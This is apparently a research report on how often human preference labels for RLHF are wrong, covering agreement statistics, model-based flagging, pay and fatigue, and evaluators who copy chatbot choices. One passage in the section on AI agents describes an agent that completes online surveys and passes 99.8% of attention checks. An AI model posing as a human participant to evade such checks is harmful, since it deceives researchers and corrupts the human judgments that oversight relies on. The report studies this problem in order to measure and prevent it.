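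Difficulty varied a lot in practice. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement from about 65%, for the least proficient evaluators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Taken at face value, these figures imply error rates of 23% and 8%. Comparisons may also get harder as models improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model matched 74% of evaluators' choices between answers from their first chatbot, but only 67% when the answers came from later models trained with RLHF. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. A fall in agreement from one model to the next therefore doesn't show that evaluators have become more careless.

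The last assumption is that evaluators err independently. Suppose instead that they all make the same mistake on one comparison in ten and err independently on the rest. They always agree on the shared mistakes, so they need to agree on only 70% of the other comparisons to reach an overall agreement rate of 73%. The total error rate is then 27%, compared with 16% under the basic conversion.

Bai and colleagues describe a mistake that their evaluators probably shared. The evaluators often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking, but call these addresses one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. When two evaluators both fail to try the link, their agreement makes the data look more reliable.

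When two people disagree about a comparison that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if every comparison has a right answer, disagreement on 27% of comparisons means an average error rate of at least 13.5%, whether or not their errors are independent. There is no comparable upper limit, because people can agree on any number of wrong answers.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the most common label from three evaluators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% we would expect if evaluators made independent errors. If all the disagreement had come from evaluators choosing at random between evenly matched responses, agreement would not have risen. But we would also expect 78% if a steady minority of evaluators had different tastes, so the result makes it less likely that random choices explain all the disagreement, without showing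 how much came from mistakes and how much from taste.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree on half of all comparisons, so 73% sounds more impressive than it is. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

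If evaluators choose the first and second answers equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% then gives κ = (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people mark single answers as harmful or harmless, and each marks 90% as harmless. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. That is slightly lower than the 0.46 given by 73% agreement on balanced comparisons.

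Kappa can't separate mistakes from differences in taste, since it is calculated from the same counts of agreement and disagreement as the agreement rate. For balanced comparisons under the assumptions of the basic conversion, it equals (1 − 2ε)². Kappa also depends on which choices the evaluators have. Yeh and colleagues measured agreement among their three new evaluators with Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two people, and got values from "fair" (above 0.2) to "moderate" (above 0.4). Agreement was higher on the pairs meant to test harmlessness than on those meant to test helpfulness, which Yeh and colleagues suggest was because evaluators often agreed that both answers were bad. The original evaluators couldn't say that both were bad, so on the same pairs they had to choose between two bad answers, perhaps arbitrarily.

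Changing the question has a similar effect. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained models on separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, and compared this method with asking for one overall preference. Evaluators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall choice. The basic conversion turns these into error rates of 19%, 21% and 26%. Some of the difference could be real, since people may make fewer mistakes when they have less to keep in mind. But two evaluators who agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer can still differ on the overall choice if one puts safety first and the other puts helpfulness first, and the conversion counts that as an error.

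### Using a model to flag wrong labels

Measuring an agreement rate requires at least two labels for the same comparison, and developers often collect only one. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. When there is only one label, researchers can use a model to find labels that may be wrong. Cleanlab, an open-source program, takes a model's predictions for examples the model wasn't trained on and flags a label when the model confidently predicts a different one.

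Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
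| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues present these as estimates of how many labels are wrong and describe the highest as severe corruption. It's hard to believe that the figure for SHP, 47.77%, measures this. If the two possible labels are equally common, a model that has learned nothing will disagree with half of the labels. The SHP figure is close to that, so it may show only that the model could hardly predict the labels. If almost half of the labels really were wrong at random, a reward model could learn almost nothing from the dataset.

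The way Pan and colleagues set up the problem may explain much of the gap between the datasets. Their method scores answers one at a time, which suits the three datasets with low rates because they come with scores for individual answers, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. Anthropic's data consists of comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 of them, roughly half of the 321,600 samples in the table, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each comparison into one "good" answer and one "bad" one. That would create false alarms even if every evaluator had chosen perfectly. The slightly worse of two good answers would be labeled "bad", and the less harmful of two harmful answers would be labeled "good". A sensible model's scores would contradict these labels.

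A low rate of flagged labels doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Cleanlab works best on mistakes that break the pattern in the data, so it tends to miss mistakes common enough to form a pattern. For example, if evaluators consistently prefer confident answers over correct ones, a model trained on their labels can learn the same preference and flag few of the resulting mistakes.

Even a fairly good model produces many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose that 50 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, and that a model judges three quarters of comparisons correctly, with errors unrelated to the evaluators'. It disputes about 38 of the wrong labels, but also about 238 of the 950 correct ones. The model therefore disputes more than a quarter of the labels, and only about one in seven of those is actually wrong. Cleanlab reduces this problem by requiring the model to be confident in its judgment,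 although a model can be confident even when it is wrong.

In an example written by Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One reply apologises for not knowing and suggests a Google search, while the other gives a long, fluent explanation containing subtle errors. The researchers considered the honest reply better, but their reward models scored the explanation much higher. If an evaluator had chosen the honest reply, a program relying on those models would probably have flagged the label, even though the researchers considered it correct.

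In their training experiments, Pan and colleagues flipped labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF and tested whether their method could cope with the errors this introduced. They treated the original labels as the truth, so these experiments can't show how many flags on the original labels mark human mistakes.

### What a committee of models found

To rely less on any one model, Yeh and colleagues checked Anthropic's labels against eight reward models chosen from the top of a public ranking. All eight agreed with 37.1% of the labels, four to seven agreed with 37.2%, one to three agreed with 18.7%, and none agreed with 7.1%.

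Some of the labels that all eight models rejected are plainly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original evaluator chose a reply that recommended talking with the dog to find out what it needed over one that suggested a large dog bed, a pillow and some toys. In another case, a user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, and only a minority of the models agreed with the label. One reply claimed not to know, and the other asked whether the user had a specific type in mind. Neither answers the question, so it's hard to call either choice a mistake.

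Yeh and colleagues sorted the problem cases from their relabelled sample of 160 comparisons by six sources of unreliability. The columns below show the mix of sources for each kind of problem case.

| Source of unreliability | All eight models rejected the label | New evaluators thought both answers bad | New evaluators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling by the original evaluator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
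| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the first source is clearly a simple mistake. The next three are differences in judgment or taste, and the last two arise because the form required evaluators to choose between two poor answers. So even when all eight models disagreed with a label, the cause was often something other than carelessness, and this was probably more common when fewer models disagreed. In the harmlessness half of the data, where both answers were often bad, 39% of the labels matched the choice of three or fewer models, compared with 21% in the helpfulness half.

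The eight models were also less independent than their number suggests. Yeh and colleagues note that developers typically train such models on datasets like UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. A unanimous verdict could therefore partly reflect GPT-4's preferences. However, the new evaluators agreed with an original label more often when more models agreed with it, so the models' verdicts do carry information about human judgments.

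The 64% allows a rough estimate of how many labels are obvious mistakes, though it covers only labels that most of the new evaluators also opposed. If it held for every label that the eight models rejected, the mistakes among them would make up 64% of 7.1%, or about 4.5% of the dataset. The true share in this group is probably below 64%, since the new evaluators sometimes sided with the original label. Yeh and colleagues also drew only 40 comparisons from this group, so the 64% could easily be off by 15 points.

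The methods give very different estimates for Anthropic's data. The agreement rate of 63% converts to an error rate of 24%, Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples, and at least five of the eight models disputed 26% of the labels. The 24% and 26% are close only by coincidence, because they depend on different assumptions. The 4.6% estimate is the only one based on people rechecking the disputed labels, so it is the best guide to simple mistakes, but it leaves out every mistake that even one of the eight models shared. The true share is probably at least a few percent, and these estimates don't rule out 15% or 20%. A developer could narrow this range by collecting repeated careful judgments on randomly drawn comparisons, instead of only on those that models dispute.

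## Time pressure, pay and fatigue in evaluation work

Casper and colleagues argue that payment per example encourages evaluators to cut corners, and simple arithmetic supports this, since working faster raises hourly pay. Measuring the effects of time pressure, fatigue and inattention requires experiments. In most of these experiments, people labelled tweets, images or survey questions instead of comparing a model's answers, so the results apply only partly to RLHF.

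### What a fixed price per comparison rewards

A proper comparison of two long answers is slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), evaluators who chose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes. Suppose a developer pays $2 for each such comparison, and an evaluator who takes half as long makes twice as many mistakes. (The price and the error rates are invented for illustration.)

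| | Careful evaluator | Hurried evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Comparisons per hour | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Earnings per hour | $17.14 | $34.29 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong labels per hour | 0.9 | 3.4 |

An evaluator who is paid $2 per comparison can double their hourly earnings by spending half as long on each one, and the same is true at any other rate. The extra mistakes they make by rushing don't reduce their pay, because the developer pays the same for wrong labels as for right ones. They can save even more time by handing the comparisons to a chatbot.

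Occasional checks barely reduce the financial advantage of hurrying. Suppose the developer rechecks one label in twenty and refuses to pay for those it finds wrong. The hurried evaluator loses an average of 2 cents per comparison and the careful one loses 1 cent, so they earn $33.94 and $17.06 an hour. To make the two speeds equally profitable, the developer would have to charge about $133 for each mistake it caught, or 67 times the price of a comparison. A fine that large isn't realistic, but losing the job could easily cost an evaluator more than $133. The threat of dismissal can therefore deter hurrying if evaluators expect checks and want to keep the work, though it deters them less when the project is about to end.

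Hourly pay removes the financial incentive to rush, but it doesn't reward accuracy. An evaluator who spends seven minutes thinking about something else earns as much as one who spends them reading both answers. A quota also brings back the time pressure, because someone who must finish 150 comparisons in an eight-hour day has an average of 3.2 minutes for each.

### Does working faster cause more mistakes?

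The table is based on the assumption that hurrying doubles the error rate, but the evidence on how much speed matters is surprisingly weak. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who spent longer answering questions about what happened in videos found slightly more of what was there (a correlation of 0.227), but the things they reported were hardly any more likely to be correct (0.036). The researchers considered the trend slight enough to ignore and worked on the design of the task instead. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) confirms an earlier finding that both very fast and very slow workers tend to be less accurate than the rest. A very slow worker may be confused or may have taken a break.

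These correlations can't show what would happen if the same person had less time, because the workers chose their own pace. This matters a lot for comparisons, where people often decide quickly because one answer is obviously better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a fast choice as a possible sign of a strong preference. Suppose an evaluator spends one minute on each easy pair and gets 5% wrong, but spends six minutes on each hard pair and gets 33% wrong. The fast labels are much more accurate than the slow ones, but cutting the six minutes to three could still make the hard labels worse.

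Kaufmann and colleagues reduce the confusion by comparing response times only within similar groups of judgments, such as those from one evaluator. In simulations, their method matched the standard one's performance with 61–83% as much data. However, a formula generated the response times, so the result shows what developers could gain if real evaluators' response times followed the same formula.

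An imposed time limit is a better test of the effect of speed. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), participants identified dog breeds in images shown for a limited time, as short as a tenth of a second for one group. Accuracy generally remained good throughout the task, though it dropped partway through for two people in that group. Participants also seemed to prefer shorter limits. The accuracy result probably doesn't carry over to long answers, because people can recognise a dog at a glance but have to read both a summary and its source to check one against the other.

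In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, with each story about 450 words long, and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest evaluator and 418 seconds for the slowest. To read both stories in that time, the fastest evaluator would have had to read 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings, which suggests skimming on at least some pairs. The researchers point out that one fast evaluator is a professional reader, and that leaving this person out changes the results about as much as leaving out a much slower one. They accept that careless labels may still explain some of the low agreement among evaluators.

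None of these studies randomly assigned evaluators to spend either two or seven minutes per comparison and then checked their labels against careful judgments. That experiment would directly show how many more mistakes evaluators make when they hurry. Existing datasets are little help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard ones don't record response times, although recording them would take little effort.

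### Fatigue and fading attention

The most detailed recent evidence on long labelling projects comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they labelled seven batches of 500 tweets over about ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

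Speed doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students' median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after their pace had levelled off.

Two of the students also began giving the same label many times in a row, especially from the fifth batch onwards. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as working on autopilot, but longer runs could also appear if later batches contained more neutral tweets. Tweet length had almost no relation to agreement, which counts against the idea that later tweets were harder, though length is a crude measure of difficulty.

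The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing delays to university deadlines, which fell during the later batches. The students couldn't see one another's labels, but when they labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, they may well have been in the same room and talking, which would raise agreement without any extra care. The decline in agreement could reflect tiredness, competing work, or the end of informal discussion, and with three evaluators it's hard to say which mattered most.

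Casper and colleagues cite *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2020) on a different kind of lapse. The paper distinguishes errors by people who haven't learned a category from "slips" by people who know it but fail to apply it. Slips are close to what this report calls simple mistakes. In the study, online workers sorted roughly 20 tweets about hurricanes into categories for 15 cents. Three tweets described people affected by the disaster. The first two came close together near the start, and the third came at the end, after a long run of other tweets.

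Workers mislabelled the first of these tweets 32% of the time, the second 18% and the third 48%. The researchers rotated the same three tweets through the three positions, so the last tweet wasn't simply harder. A second group saw the tweets at even intervals and mislabelled them 13%, 25% and 18% of the time. Since this group's error rate didn't jump at the end, the long gap is a better explanation for the 48% than tiredness. The evidence is thin, however, with 44 responses in the first group and a p-value of 0.03.

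An evaluator comparing chatbot answers could make a similar mistake with a rule that rarely matters. Someone who has judged fifty harmless recipes and travel plans may forget the instruction about medical advice when a question about drug doses appears. This extrapolates from labelling tweets to comparing answers. The study also supports only part of the claim that Casper and colleagues cite it for. Pandey and colleagues list time constraints, workload and stress as likely causes of error, but say they left these factors out of their experiments.

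Few studies have measured fatigue in preference labelling itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) divided 15 professional evaluators into three groups of five, and each group used a different form to record preferences. It reports that evaluators using its proposed form took 38.1 seconds per example, compared with 45.2 seconds for a plain choice between two answers, and that the quality of their labels declined less over long sessions. With five people per group, one or two diligent evaluators could produce these differences, so this is weak evidence about how the form affects fatigue.

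In the study of story comparisons, evaluators kept a fairly constant pace over all 60 pairs and showed no sign of rushing towards the end. That is mildly reassuring about fatigue, but it doesn't guarantee that they stayed attentive, since someone who skims every pair would also keep a constant pace.

### Inattention on crowdwork platforms

Much of the evidence on careless work comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay and psychologists recruit many of their study participants. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020), which Casper and colleagues also cite, compared four waves of survey data collected before, during and after the summer of 2018. Starting that summer, more participants failed checks designed to catch invalid answers, a standard personality test became less reliable, and some well-established findings failed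 to replicate.

*The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people were using virtual private servers to get into studies fraudulently, so inattention may not have been the main cause of this decline. Someone who lies to get into a study and then clicks at random isn't making simple mistakes in the sense used here, because they never tried to judge anything.

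Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, asked participants to rate how well each statement in 27 contradictory pairs described them. One pair was "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the statements should tend to agree with one and disagree with the other, so the ratings should be negatively correlated. The correlation was clearly negative for 21 of the 27 pairs on Connect, a rival platform, but positive for more than 96% of the pairs on MTurk.

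Kay found that 48% of 400 MTurk participants gave answers that were positively correlated across the contradictory pairs, as did 43% of 600 others he had selected for experience and high approval ratings. On the rival platforms Connect and Prolific, with 100 participants each, the figures were 1% and zero.

All four groups earned $1.15 for the survey however quickly they finished it, so they had the same incentive to hurry. The large difference between platforms suggests that payment per task doesn't make carelessness inevitable. The people a platform admits and what they would lose if caught being careless probably matter more.

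Kay also explains that careless people can produce positive correlations because they often give the same response to many questions in a row instead of answering at random. The equivalent in RLHF would be an evaluator who always picks the answer on the left. If the software shuffles the order of the answers, this evaluator will be right about half the time and won't favour any type of answer.

Estimates of carelessness on MTurk run as high as 97.4%, from a study in which only 2.6% of participants gave usable data. In *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) call that 2.6% unusually low and attribute it partly to misunderstandings about how to use the platform. Such rates are a poor guide to error rates in RLHF because developers of early chatbots and summarisers often trained their evaluators or dropped poor performers. A survey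 participant who finds the questions pointless may also behave differently from a contractor with months of work at stake.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a much lower figure from preference labelling. It discarded 151 of 972 judgments (15.5%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Because that total includes data that was merely incomplete, the share due to inattention is unknown.

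### What is known about working conditions

Many evaluators have contracts with outside suppliers rather than with the AI companies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews press reports and academic research on these workers. The reports describe low pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes, little mental health support, and pressure to keep working while distressed. Some suppliers also charge their clients far more than they pay their workers.

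Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. In December 2024, SFGate reported on a lawsuit that accused Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, of widespread wage theft.

These reports make it plausible that some evaluators work under conditions that produce mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens in RLHF. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read or watch violent and abusive material to classify it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that there is much less direct evidence about people who compare answers. Public sources also rarely reveal whether the same workers do both jobs. A low hourly wage isn't evidence of a high error rate. To connect working conditions to mistakes, a developer would need to record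 pay, quotas and time per comparison alongside the accuracy of the labels.

### Could stress shift a whole workforce's judgments?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stress could shift many evaluators' preferences in the same direction, as well as make them careless. They suggest that distressed evaluators may favour answers that open with emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation before any practical advice. They present this as a hypothesis and propose an audit to look for signs of it, but report no measured effect.

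Their basic model is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that evaluators prefer the more validating of two answers under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels comes from stressed evaluators, and stress raises that probability by δ, the overall probability is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose evaluators would normally split evenly between the two answers, but 20% of labels come from stressed evaluators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. That answer then wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score it about 0.12 higher than the other answer, when it should score them equally. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this gap.

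Evaluators who share an office, a manager and a schedule may also have correlated judgments. This makes the average much less precise, though it doesn't change the size of the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels estimate the average only as precisely as labels from 48 independent people would. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF evaluators, so the 0.1 is illustrative, as are the values of f and δ.

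Agreement rates might not reveal such a shift, because evaluators who make the same mistake still agree with one another. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal it either, because those labels would contain the same shift.

The proposed direction of the shift is less convincing than the arithmetic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base it on attachment research, which suggests that distressed people seek comfort, and on research showing that people use their feelings as information when they judge things. But a worker who has read about suicide all afternoon might just as easily lose patience with emotional language and pick whichever answer is shorter. It's also unclear whether the resulting labels would be simple mistakes, because an evaluator might withdraw them after a month away from the work but not after a second look on the same day.

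The proposed pilot study would give the same 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly published language model, and measure how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. This would test whether the study's measures can detect such a style. It couldn't settle the question, because a company may train a chatbot to be warm on purpose, and because the preference ratings that Tulu's developers collected came from GPT-4o rather than people.

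Testing this directly requires records that only developers hold, showing who gave each label and when, how long they had been working, when they took breaks, and what material they had already seen. The hypothesis predicts that the same evaluator will increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material, even after accounting for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions.

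Even a clear drift in those records could have another cause, such as a change in the mix of tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also suggest controlled experiments that compare judgments under neutral and stressful conditions, though they warn that deliberately distressing people raises ethical problems. A safer experiment would give some existing evaluators, chosen at random, longer breaks or less disturbing material, then have everyone judge the same ordinary comparisons.

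## Evaluators who hand the work to a chatbot

Casper and colleagues' worry about human oversight applies whenever an evaluator copies a chatbot's choice of the better answer. The copied label may well be right, and it is a simple mistake only if the evaluator would withdraw it after reading both answers. But even when the label is right, the developer wrongly believes that a person made the judgment.

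### The summarisation studies of 2023

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how often MTurk workers handed a writing task to a chatbot. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries.

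To find the machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text came from ChatGPT. They trained it on summaries people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, and on summaries ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on test summaries of known origin. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had caught only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

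The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 of them (33%) a probability above 98%. The published estimate of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is larger, with 95% confidence intervals that together run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, including copying and pasting. The classifier didn't use these records, so they provide a separate check on it. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting, and the classifier marked all five as human at the stricter cut-off. Another 13 summaries involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract, which suggests the pasted text came from somewhere else. The classifier marked 10 of these as machine-written. Both results support the estimate, but five typed summaries are too few to rule out false alarms. A classifier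 that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still mark all five as human about 24% of the time.

The rate for comparisons is probably lower, at least when the answers are short. A chatbot can do nearly all the work of writing a summary, but to have it compare two poems, an evaluator has to copy in the prompt and both poems, and reading them would be almost as quick. The temptation is stronger with long answers that take seven minutes to compare properly. This method couldn't measure the rate for comparisons, because a choice between two answers leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

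### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention AI. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups, which differed in their instructions and in how hard it was to copy the text. The table gives the estimated share who used a language model.

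| Instructions | Ordinary text | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Please use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI; we will be monitoring | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The polite request made no difference by itself. The estimate fell from 27.6% to 24.0% after the blunt request, but that drop could be due to chance. Combining the blunt request with either obstacle cut the estimate to about 16%, a relative drop of more than 40%.

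Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot did not reliably detect use. The researchers had strong evidence against 31 workers, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type. Only 11 admitted it, despite a promise that their answers wouldn't affect their pay or accounts. Among workers who faced no obstacle to copying, the blunt request cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%. The classifier's estimate fell much less, so the request may have made people more reluctant to confess without changing their behaviour much.

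Prevention also had drawbacks. Disabling copying and pasting removed some of the evidence that researchers use to detect chatbot use. Workers who received the blunt request omitted more of the important terms from their summaries, even when the classifier judged that they had written the summaries themselves.

### Newer measurements

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, though a drop from four people to none could easily be chance.

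On MTurk, they also tried disabling copying and pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

The survey also tested people's understanding of a paragraph with a multiple-choice question. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some of these people used a chatbot for the written answers but clicked on the multiple-choice options themselves without paying attention. If evaluators do the same, careless clicking may be a bigger problem in comparisons than copying from a chatbot.

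The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a task and helped to answer it. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of the people had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share didn't rise over time.

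People used chatbots to choose answers as well as write them. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a restricted range, and 55% involved subjective responses such as preferences and evaluations. These figures don't give the rate of assistance on choices, which also depends on how many of the 712,930 submissions asked for one. Assistance was more common on tasks that paid more and took longer, so slow comparisons of long answers could be more vulnerable. But consulting a chatbot takes time, which may partly explain the link with duration.

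Of the 408 people, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In RLHF, where one evaluator may give thousands of labels, a few such people could affect a large part of a dataset.

The 1% estimate may be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and three quarters of the participants regularly used another AI service. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study selected regular ChatGPT users. Still, it covers more than 127,000 studies, while the estimate of a third comes from a task that researchers chose because it was easy to hand to a chatbot. The 1% estimate is the better starting point for short comparisons on a well-run platform, but neither figure is a good guide for long or technical ones. None of these studies gives a separate rate for people who compare answers to train a model.

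### AI agents and what platforms detect

An AI agent could replace the person altogether. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completes online surveys without help. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials, so passing one no longer shows that a person is present.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that getting through a survey is easier than keeping an account on a platform for months. According to the paper, platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant's identity and behaviour over time, check devices, and look for unusual patterns across many accounts. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

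AI agents seem to be rare so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Chatbots did better than people on nearly all the study's measures of quality, but the flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts. In a test, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can verify this, because Prolific hasn't given external researchers access to the detector.

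Identity checks also do little to stop a real person from using a chatbot in another window. Prolific offers a separate detector for this, but Sehgal and colleagues note that it covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss an evaluator who copies a chatbot's choice between two answers. Explicit bans did little either, as the researchers who ran the studies approved and paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Companies that manage evaluators for AI developers could watch them more closely, but Prolific's claims are not evidence that they do.

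### What an undisclosed machine label changes

Suppose a user asks a model to adapt a recipe for four people to serve six. One answer is short and correct, while the other is longer and friendlier but doubles every quantity. Three evaluators each paste the pair into the same chatbot, which picks the longer answer, and all three copy its choice. The developer sees three matching labels and has no reason to check them, although any of the evaluators could have caught the error by checking one quantity.

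The same thing can happen across a whole dataset. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that evaluators working alone are each wrong 16% of the time, independently. The 73% agreement typical of early RLHF projects implies this error rate. Suppose also that the chatbot is wrong only 10% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question.

| | Three people judging independently | Three people copying one chatbot |
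|---|---|---|
| Individual labels that are wrong | 16% | 10% |
| Comparisons on which all three agree | 60% | 100% |
| Majority labels that are wrong | 7% | 10% |
| Error rate implied by their agreement | 16% | 0% |

A single copied label is more accurate than a single independent one, but the majority of three copied labels is less accurate than the majority of three independent ones, because voting can't remove an error that all three copies share. The independent evaluators also split on 40% of comparisons, and the developer can recheck those. Copied labels never split, so they don't show which comparisons to recheck.

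The problem is worse if two of the three evaluators copy the chatbot and the third does the work. The two always outvote the third, so the only human judgment never affects the result. The honest evaluator agrees with each of the others 77% of the time, while each copier's agreement with the other two evaluators averages 89%. A developer who dismisses the evaluator with the lowest agreement will therefore dismiss the honest one.

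Real chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, but they are consistent enough for the example to matter. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, different language models agreed on more than 90% of 300 comparisons, while people agreed on almost 80%. Evaluators who consult different chatbots could therefore still look unusually reliable. Some of that agreement must come from the models being right, but they can also share a weakness. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports that, on examples designed to mislead, a language model scored about 36% when it compared two answers directly and 52% when it rated each answer separately. Guessing would score 50%. An evaluator in a hurry would most likely ask for the direct comparison.

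Developers who openly use AI feedback also face shared errors, but they can trace and correct them more easily. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, lists the models that labelled its preference data, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and, in the final stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one of these models favoured long answers, a developer who had recorded the source of each label could have another model or people relabel the affected comparisons. When evaluators secretly copy from a chatbot, the records show only which evaluator submitted each label. The developer may then give that person clearer instructions or longer breaks, which won't correct the chatbot's errors.

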